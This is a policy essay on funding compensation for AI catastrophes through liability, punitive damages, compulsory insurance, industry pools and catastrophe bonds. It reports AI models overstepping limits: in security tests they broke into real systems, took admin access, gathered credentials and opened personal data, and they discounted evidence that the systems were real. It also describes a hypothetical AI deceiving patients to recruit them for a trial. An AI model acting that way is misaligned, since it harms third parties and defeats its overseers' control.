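The estimate covers what the insurance industry could bear, which is far more than it now sells to any one AI company. Fully insuring a $30 billion loss would take 600 policies at AIUC's maximum of $50 million, or a hundred times OpenAI's reported cover. If a developer with $300 million of cover caused $100 billion of damage, its insurers would pay 0.3% of it. The estimate should be treated with some caution, because several of its authors work for companies that would gain from a larger private market.

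## Catastrophic misuse and losses larger than a company's assets

A company that owes more in damages than it can pay is judgment-proof, and has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) concludes that such a company takes too few precautions and does too much of the dangerous activity. Liability can also fail when the developer is able to pay, if a criminal uses its model to do the damage and nobody can prove the connection.

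### A safeguard that isn't worth buying

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss each year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Gain from halving the chance of disaster | $500 million | $50 million |
| Gain from halving the size of the disaster | $500 million | $0 |

If a safeguard that halves the chance costs $200 million a year, the company won't buy it, even though the net gain to society would be $300 million a year. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $400 billion. The company also has no reason to spend anything on limiting the damage, such as on a faster way to shut the system down, because it would go bankrupt whether the disaster caused $500 billion in losses or $1 trillion.

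A negligence rule gives the company a somewhat stronger reason to act than strict liability does. If a court would count the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would remove the company's liability and save it $100 million a year instead of $50 million. The larger saving is still only half the safeguard's price.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other things that can weaken a company's incentives, including the hope of a government rescue. If the owners expected the state to save half the company's value, halving the chance of disaster would be worth only $25 million to them.

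Victims might collect much less than the company was worth before the disaster, because part of that value is future profit that would disappear. They would also have to share what was left with other creditors. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If its suppliers claimed all $800 billion and shared the $131 billion proportionally with the victims of a $1 trillion disaster, the victims would get about 7 cents for each dollar of harm. The suppliers would probably claim less, since they could sell the computing to someone else.

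### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

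Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's statement about insurers is easier to check, and it is consistent with Trout and colleagues' estimate that the whole private market can cover at most roughly $50 billion. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil puts the largest existing policies at around $10 billion. That would cover about 760 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million per death.

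### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Compulsory insurance would make more money available, but only as much as insurers could pay. Weil would instead charge developers for the risk of a disaster when their systems cause smaller injuries. The argument in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* has five steps:

1. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of advanced AI, while other people bear much of the risk. Developers will therefore be careful enough only if they expect to pay for the harm.
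2. Negligence is too narrow to achieve this. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Courts should therefore apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting and pet tigers.
3. Some harms are too large for victims to collect damages, because the company would go bankrupt or the courts would no longer be working.
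4. Some smaller injuries have the same causes as a possible disaster, so a developer that works to prevent them also makes the disaster less likely.
5. Courts should therefore add the expected cost of the disaster to the damages in those smaller cases.

The added sums would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the claimant's loss. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. They can prove an ordinary injury, but the case also shows that the developer released a system that deceives people to complete its task.

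Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm for which victims could never collect, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss in all the cases where victims can collect.
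- EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of EP over all the cases where victims can collect.

Take the company worth $100 billion again. A $1 trillion disaster would leave $900 billion unpaid. If that disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, N is $900 million. Suppose the company's system is also expected to cause $90 million of smaller injuries, some through deception and some through simple mistakes.

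| | Deception | Simple mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss to claimants | $30 million | $60 million |
| EP | 1 | 0.25 |
| EP ÷ EA, where EA is 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Punitive damages per $1 million of loss | $20 million | $5 million |
| Total punitive damages | $600 million | $300 million |

The company's expected payments are now $900 million in punitive damages and $100 million in liability for the disaster itself, which together equal the $1 billion of expected harm. Halving the chance of the disaster would save the company $500 million, so it buys the $200 million safeguard. Limiting the size of the disaster would also save it money.

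### Too few warnings

Weil accepts that this works only if the smaller cases, or "warning shots", happen much more often than disasters. If there are 1,000 of them for every disaster, the unpaid $900 billion comes to $900 million a case, which the company can afford. With ten, it comes to $90 billion a case, or nearly everything the company has. With two, it comes to $450 billion a case, so the company couldn't pay in full for the smaller cases either.

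A developer might also prevent the smaller injuries that serve as warnings without making a disaster less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and relies on EP to reduce it, because injuries that have little to do with the larger risk would bring only small punitive awards. The formula also protects against it in another way. If the developer halved the smaller injuries but left N unchanged, the award per dollar of loss would double and the total would still be $900 million.

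But a company that prevented all the smaller injuries would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous its system remained. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would cause no smaller injuries to serve as warnings. If warnings seem likely to be rare, Weil falls back on requiring approval before release.

### Estimating the risk and collecting the award

To estimate N, Weil suggests that testers examine specific ways a system could cause a disaster. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances were 10% and 1%, and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion. Adding up these figures gives a minimum, since the testers won't think of every way a system could cause a disaster.

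Jurors would then have to choose between rival experts. Weil replies that their awards don't need to be accurate, as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. That works for awards a company can afford. But suppose the right award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $150 billion. A company with $100 billion would pay $75 billion on average, because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion of the larger award.

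American law also restricts punitive damages. A claimant generally has to prove malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits the award relative to the claimant's loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the loss would be acceptable, so courts would probably not allow the $20 million award for a $1 million loss. In 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A 1993 decision is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant far more.

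Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls for making punitive damages more widely available. Legislators could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't override a constitutional limit.

In an article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should have a "subsidiary" role, mainly filling gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers put risks on other people. For disasters that give few warnings, van der Merwe and his co-authors have the better argument, and Weil comes close to conceding this by proposing approval before release as a fallback.

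### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. In a September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

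Weil's proposal depends on cases like these, which may reveal a danger much larger than the damage they did. Three developers reported such incidents in one year, which suggests that these warnings are not especially rare.

Choosing a value for EP would be hard, though. Anthropic could have prevented the break-ins by keeping the tests off the internet, but that might do little to stop a released model from attacking real systems, which would suggest a low EP. However, Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Training them to stop when they saw such evidence would reduce the larger danger too, so a claimant's expert could argue that EP is high.

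The awards would also far exceed the constitutional limit. Suppose N was $900 million and the only cases came from four companies that had each spent $200,000 on repairs. Each company would receive $225 million in punitive damages, more than 1,000 times its loss, while a limit of nine times its loss would allow $1.8 million. Current law might not allow any punitive damages, because a configuration error looks more like carelessness than recklessness.

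A developer that expected to pay $225 million a case would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about break-ins by its models. Victims might never find out whose model was responsible, so Weil's proposal would have to require developers to report break-ins and impose heavy penalties for hiding them.

### When a user commits the crime

If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, the criminal owes the damages but may have disappeared or spent the money, so the developer may be the only party able to pay. Whether it has to pay depends largely on whether the crime breaks the chain of responsibility between the developer's conduct and the loss.

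American courts have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen that kind of crime. A storage company that leaves its warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the thief, because theft is the danger that locks are meant to prevent. A developer that released a powerful hacking model with no safeguards would be in a similar position. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the shooting.

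The harder cases involve safeguards the developer knows are imperfect. In one of Weil's examples, a developer does all the usual testing, but a user bypasses the model's safeguards and runs a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe someone else helped to cause, but only if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough. Strict liability would cover the scam if a court treated misuse as a foreseeable danger of releasing the model.

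AI developers can be compared to gun makers, whom Congress largely protected in 2005 from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. That distinction is weaker for hacking, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help attackers exploit it as well as help engineers repair it. The developer may therefore have to check who is using the model.

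How much a developer owes can also depend on the state. Suppose a fraud costs its victims $100 million and a jury assigns the developer 10% of the responsibility. Some states would let the victims collect the whole $100 million from the developer, which could then try to recover $90 million from the criminal. Others would limit the developer's payment to $10 million.

Many victims will never sue a developer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and the victim's insurer may never learn that AI was involved. A developer that runs its own model may have a record of the attacker's requests, but the victim would have to know which developer to ask.

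### Models that anyone can download

There may be no such record if the attacker used an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The attacker can run it on a private computer and train it further to remove its safeguards.

Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable, even if the attacker had modified the model somewhat. But suppose a company with no assets in the United States publishes a model for free, an anonymous user removes its safeguards, and a criminal downloads that version to attack an American hospital. The hospital would have to identify the model, prove that it made a difference, and then enforce any judgment abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but these would help only if the developer had enough money to pay.

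A state could charge cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers, but a criminal with suitable computers can run one without a cloud company. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so the best time to intervene is before publication, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was Binance's own, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

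The share of the loss due to AI depends on what the hackers could have done without the tool. If they had no other way in, the tool was a necessary cause of the whole $6.3 billion loss. If they would have got in anyway, its share is zero. If it raised their chance of success from 40% to 50%, its share is a fifth of the loss, or about $1.3 billion. Here a court that asked whether the tool had more likely than not made the difference would award nothing, because the probability that it did is only 20%.

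Even a correct share wouldn't settle who should pay. Binance chose to use the tool, so any loss Binance bears itself is not an external cost. Customers who aren't repaid do bear an external cost, but the cause may be Binance's decision to give the tool too much access rather than a fault in the underlying model. A charge on the model's developer would do little to make Binance more careful.

### California's penalty ceiling

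California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report the risks of their systems and their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That is at most a thousandth of a billion-dollar loss. For the company with a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, the expected penalty is $1,000 a year, and halving the chance would save it $500 a year.

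The penalty applies to breaches of the law's transparency rules and doesn't limit what victims can claim in court. Schwarcz and Wolff support the law's emphasis on reporting, but the maximum penalty may be too low even to make developers report. If courts adopted Weil's proposal, a developer that reported a break-in might owe its victim $225 million, while one that hid an incident the law required it to report would be fined at most $1 million per violation.

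## Compulsory insurance, industry pools and state guarantees

Massachusetts began requiring drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, as CSIS recounts. This lets a pedestrian collect damages from a driver with no savings. Several writers want a similar rule for AI developers. But private insurers couldn't pay for the largest AI disasters, so these plans would also draw money from other developers or the state. Many of the plans borrow from how the United States insures nuclear power stations.

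### How nuclear insurance works

Private insurers refused to cover commercial nuclear power on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that a reactor's owner must accept all liability to the public and give up most legal defences after a nuclear accident. If a faulty valve caused the accident, the owner's insurance would still pay, and victims wouldn't have to work out whether to blame the valve's maker.

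The money comes in layers. These figures are from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* (the NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, at up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
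| Above that | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and reactor owners share the other $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million per reactor. An owner whose reactors have run perfectly still has to pay. But the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take over six years.

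Claims from the worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, didn't reach the second layer. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* puts the liability claims and legal costs at about $71 million, roughly half the first layer at the time.

### Who bears the loss above the cap

The act caps owners' liability at the total of these layers, a little over $16 billion. If an accident cost $100 billion, about $84 billion would be uncovered. The act commits Congress to consider further relief but names no source of funds for it, so victims would bear the remaining loss unless Congress voted to compensate them with taxpayers' money.

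Critics call the liability cap a subsidy to the nuclear industry, according to EBSCO, while the American Nuclear Society emphasises how little the act costs taxpayers. Both can be right, because a company can benefit from a limit on its liability even in years when nobody makes a claim. If each reactor had a one in 100,000 chance per year of a $100 billion accident, the expected uncovered loss would be about $840,000 per reactor per year. At one in 1,000, it would be $84 million. The cap is a subsidy of that size compared with a rule requiring owners to insure the whole harm, though most of it comes from the people living near reactors.

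Abolishing the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap wouldn't necessarily help victims of a nuclear accident. Suppose the reactor's owner is worth $10 billion. Without the act, victims of a $100 billion accident could collect at most $10 billion plus any insurance the owner had chosen to buy. With the act, they can collect over $16 billion, but the owner contributes only about $166 million for each of its reactors. The act gives victims more money but leaves the company that caused the accident with less to lose, so safety depends more on inspectors.

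### Terrorism insurance in Britain and the United States

Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover. Insurers pay part of their premiums into a fund, which Pool Re uses to cover their larger losses. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re money. In 2018 Pool Re also began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism.

American insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often wouldn't lend without this cover, which held up large construction projects. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government now shares the losses from very large attacks. An insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines the act covers, and then 20% of the remaining claims. An insurer with $1 billion in these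 premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, although it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues see the American scheme as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence of moral hazard. The scheme requires the treasury secretary to certify an act of terrorism, so it might cover a terrorist attack that used AI, but not a developer's own mistake.

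### Compulsory cover for AI developers

In 2024 Trout proposed a version of the nuclear rules for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The developer would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. No one else would be liable, so victims wouldn't have to choose between suing the developer, the deployer and the cloud company. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

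Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's estimate of the probability of harm to the developer's own. In the example based on Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an insurer that put the chance of harm at one in twenty would have charged the overconfident developer for that risk before the release. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suspects that the company most willing to race ahead also underestimates the danger most.

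But a limit on liability can leave a large developer with less reason to take care. Without a limit, the company worth $100 billion with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm has an expected loss of $100 million a year. A $20 billion limit would reduce that to $20 million. Making only the developer liable also has a drawback, because deployers make dangerous choices too. If such a rule had covered the Binance theft, the exchange would have had less reason to restrict what its AI tool could do.

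Trout's 2025 article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes. The requirement would not extend to routine harms such as a chatbot's wrong answer, because customers who receive bad answers already give developers a reason to improve. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover.

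A single insurer could pay for precautions that no developer would buy alone. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $300 million and would reduce each of five developers' expected losses by $100 million. No developer would gain by funding it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $500 million. Developers also couldn't avoid a strict inspection by switching to a more lenient insurer.

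Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their owner, because they are not independent enough to restrain that owner. Google and Microsoft already have captives of this kind. If developers refused to form a mutual, the state could make insurers set up a joint underwriting company to cover them, probably at higher premiums. The nuclear industry has both a joint underwriting company, American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of liability cover, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

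### Making other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. If one fails, the others in the state help pay its policyholders.

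Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. If it happened, the developer would pay $100 billion, and three rivals with 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk would pay $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. The rivals together expect to pay $100 million a year, the same as the developer. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the developer $50 million a year and the rivals $50 million. If it cost $80 million a year, the developer wouldn't buy it alone, but everyone would gain if the rivals paid half.

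To make such a deal, the rivals would need to know a lot about one another's systems, which are usually secret. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and shared safety tools, and suggests exempting those agreements from competition law. The rivals might still prefer to lobby against the scheme.

Under this formula, a developer that made its models much safer without using less computing power or losing revenue would owe the same share of a rival's disaster. A tax on tokens has the same weakness. The developer would still have a reason to prevent its own disasters, because Friedman's preferred version makes a developer spend everything it has before the others contribute. He would allow exceptions for a company whose failure might make AI more dangerous, for example because a less careful company might buy its technology. The others' contributions could then be loans that the failing company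 had to repay.

A disaster might also reduce the rivals' ability to pay. If one developer's model caused $1 trillion of damage, customers and investors could desert the whole industry just as its members received a bill for $900 billion.

### A federal backstop held in reserve

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but not introduce it yet. The backstop would be a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers and the industry cover. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, Congress promises only to consider paying.

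The law would have to define in advance which AI catastrophes qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS recommends specifying which failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. It also wants the government to collect data on AI incidents first, so that Congress has some idea of the losses it is agreeing to cover.

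The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a specialist market would develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But the guarantee has value from the day the government makes it, even if it never pays any cash. If there is a 1% chance each year that the government will have to pay $20 billion, providing the guarantee for free gives away cover worth $200 million a year. The government could charge developers that amount, with higher charges for careless ones.

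Governments may prefer to keep the price of insurance low to encourage companies to use AI. In March 2026 four Chinese agencies called for a national system of reserves to support insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, with pilots in three regions. CSIS admires the decisiveness of this approach but doesn't recommend copying it. Cheap insurance can speed up adoption, but it doesn't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

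### How far AI resembles nuclear power

The United States has 94 operating reactors at 54 sites, according to Legis1. Each is licensed and stays in one place, so the government knows whom to charge and insurers know where to send their engineers. An AI developer, by contrast, can run copies of a model in dozens of data centres and change it every few weeks. If the developer publishes the model's weights, neither it nor an insurer can inspect what other people do with them.

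A nuclear accident is also easier to trace than an AI-assisted cyberattack, because investigators can measure radiation and usually identify the plant it came from.

A pool also does little to spread risk if it has few members. Raising $20 billion from 95 reactors would cost their owners about $211 million per reactor. If there were five leading AI developers and the one that caused the disaster was bankrupt, the other four would have to pay $5 billion each. Foreign developers could stay out of the pool unless the state made joining a condition of selling their models in the country.

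AI failures are easier to study than nuclear accidents, which helps insurers. As Trout points out, testers can attack a copy of an AI system cheaply and repeatedly, but nobody can cause a meltdown as a test. The small number of leading developers also makes it easier to decide who must buy cover. The nuclear insurance model therefore suits accidents at a few large, identifiable companies better than the misuse of AI models that anyone can download.

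### Do insurers make their customers safer?

A pool or guarantee can pay victims without preventing any harm. Trout's case for compulsory cover depends on insurers preventing more harm than moral hazard causes. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would, because of what happened with cyber insurance.

Most companies didn't have to report cyberattacks unless the attackers had taken personal data, so insurers had few records of how often other attacks happened or what they cost. To judge a customer's security, insurers sent long questionnaires, which often missed technical details such as whether the customer had set up its encryption properly. They based most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so sharply and unexpectedly that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

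Insurers also found it easier to protect customers from lawsuits than from hackers. After a breach, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings out of written records, in case a claimant used them in court. This made it harder for insurers to learn which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour with AI, where there is even less agreement on the right precautions.

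Trout accepts much of this, including the problem with lawyers, but argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and generally require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout adds that a premium based on revenue still discourages growth in a risky business. It does, but only in the way a flat tax on oil tankers reduces the number of voyages without improving the ships' hulls.

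Trout also studied nuclear, terrorism and pandemic insurance, and concludes that insurers price catastrophes quite well when they knowingly cover them. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, but did the research before joining and without its funding. The nuclear evidence is the strongest. Insurers estimated the accident rate in the 1970s far better than the government did, and serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to insurance, because insurers inspect the plants but so do the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a body the owners set up after Three Mile Island.

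Once insurers recognised the dangers of terrorism and pandemics, they chose to avoid covering them rather than help reduce them. Before September 2001, many policies covered terrorism without charging for it, and afterwards insurers withdrew that cover. In 2006 ISO, the company behind the standard AI exclusions, issued an exclusion for viruses. Many American businesses therefore had no cover for their losses from Covid-19, which cost the country about $16 trillion by the estimate Trout uses. Trout expects insurers to respond to AI catastrophes in the same way, and so proposes making cover compulsory.

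Even a compulsory insurer might do too little to prevent the largest losses, because it would bear only a small part of them. Suppose a mutual covers the first $20 billion of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. It expects to pay $20 million a year, so halving the chance would save it $10 million a year. That would justify hiring some good inspectors, but not insisting on a $200 million safeguard that would save society $500 million a year, particularly since the mutual's owners would have to pay for the safeguard.

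Insurers can reduce risk if they can check a customer's precautions, reward those precautions with lower premiums, and lose a lot of money when they fail. Cyber insurers mostly did the first two badly. A specialised AI mutual could do them better, but the state would still have to set safety standards for harm that the mutual would never pay for. Trout's suggestion that regulating the most advanced AI "can be largely outsourced to the market" is too optimistic for disasters much larger than the pool could cover.

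### The bills of 2026 and Anthropic's position

Several laws and bills would create independent verifiers whose findings insurers could use. In June 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require developers of cutting-edge models to hire a licensed verifier every six months if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five verifiers to operate in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. CSIS supports this approach in a report paid for by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the approach.

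Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the verifiers would need a licence, and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. But a verifier that approved a dangerous model might lose only its licence, while an insurer would have to pay claims.

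A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go further and presume that the developer of a verified system isn't liable for the harms the verifier checked for. Claimants could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence that the developer committed intentional misconduct or deceived the verifier. This would make insurance cheaper even if verification prevented no injuries, because victims would bear more of the cost.

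Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in November that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that obeying those laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone wouldn't ensure safety. But he would hold AI companies responsible only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with each party paying according to its fault.

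That is a negligence rule, and it would greatly limit what compulsory liability insurance could do. If a careful developer's model still caused a catastrophe, the insurer would owe the victims nothing, however large the pool.

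## Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurance pools and state guarantees pay for disasters with money from developers or taxpayers, whereas a catastrophe bond uses money from investors. The investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their investment if a defined disaster happens. Such bonds date from the 1990s, when several natural disasters in the United States made insurers rethink their methods, according to LSE's *The challenge of physical climate risks*. Two proposals published in 2026 would have AI developers issue catastrophe bonds.

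### How a catastrophe bond works

Beazley, an insurer that covers companies against cyberattacks, raised $300 million from catastrophe bonds in December 2025. The riskiest $60 million of it, called Class C, works as follows, on the terms in Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*:

1. Beazley, the sponsor, buys cover from PoleStar Re, a separate company in Bermuda that exists only to issue these bonds.
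2. PoleStar Re sells $60 million of bonds to investors and holds their money in safe assets.
3. Beazley pays for the cover, and the investors receive 10.5% a year on top of what the safe assets earn. This extra interest is the spread, and the investors' regular payment is the coupon.
4. The trigger, the event that makes the bond pay out, is a single cyber event that costs Beazley more than $500 million. Investors lose more as the cost rises, and lose everything at $600 million.
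5. If nothing sets off the trigger by the end of 2028, the investors get their $60 million back.

An attack that cost Beazley $550 million would therefore take half the investors' money, or $30 million.

The expected loss on Class C was 2.05% a year, or about $1.2 million, while Beazley pays a spread of $6.3 million, 5.1 times the expected loss. Investors want several times the expected loss because they could lose everything at once and because the estimate may be wrong.

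Beazley has to add up its claims before it can collect, but some bonds pay out based on a measurement. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a $200 million hurricane bond based on air pressure. A grid divides the island and nearby sea into 19 boxes, each with a pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with its central pressure below the threshold, Jamaica receives between 30% and 100% of the $200 million, depending on how low the pressure is. The expected loss is 2.48% a year and the spread is 6.75%, only 2.7 times the expected loss.

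Jamaica's previous bond paid its full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. An outside firm confirmed the payout nine days after the storm reached land, and the money was due by 1 December, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*.

### Reti and Weil's proposal

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor bonds against disasters such as an AI-run cyberattack on the power grid. Developers might do so voluntarily, in case courts hold them liable, or regulators could make it a condition of a licence. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*), so he might gain from such a market.

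Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year, though they say the true figure is highly uncertain. To that 2% they add 4 to 6 times as much, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $357 million of cover at a 14% coupon or $500 million at 10%.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula counts the expected loss one time too many. The multiples in Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* are the whole spread divided by the expected loss, so a multiple of 4 to 6 would give a spread of only 8% to 12%.

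| Method | Yearly price at 2% expected loss | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual definition, multiple of 4 | 8% | $625 million |
| Usual definition, multiple of 6 | 12% | $417 million |
| Reti and Weil, multiple of 4 | 10% | $500 million |
| Reti and Weil, multiple of 6 | 14% | $357 million |
| Average multiple on Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds, 10.71 | 21.4% | $233 million |

The mistake matters little, because Class C pays 10.5% for almost the same expected loss. But Beazley had to pay much more in 2024, when cyber bonds were newer, and the first AI bond would probably be priced closer to the 2024 level.

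Even $500 million would cover only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster, or 0.05% of the $1 trillion disaster in the earlier examples. If each developer had its own bond, $10 million a year would buy it only $71 million to $100 million of cover, well below the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly already has.

Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At their prices, a market that size would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year. It would also be several times larger than the market for tradable cyber bonds, which was $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

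Bonds are an expensive form of cover because the maximum payment has to sit in an account from the first day. An insurer can use the same reserves to back many policies, as long as the policyholders are unlikely to claim at the same time. Trout and colleagues note that bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

### A coupon that rewards safety

Part of the coupon each developer pays would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score based on independent tests of the developer's models and audits of its safety practices. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, in that a safer developer would pay less.

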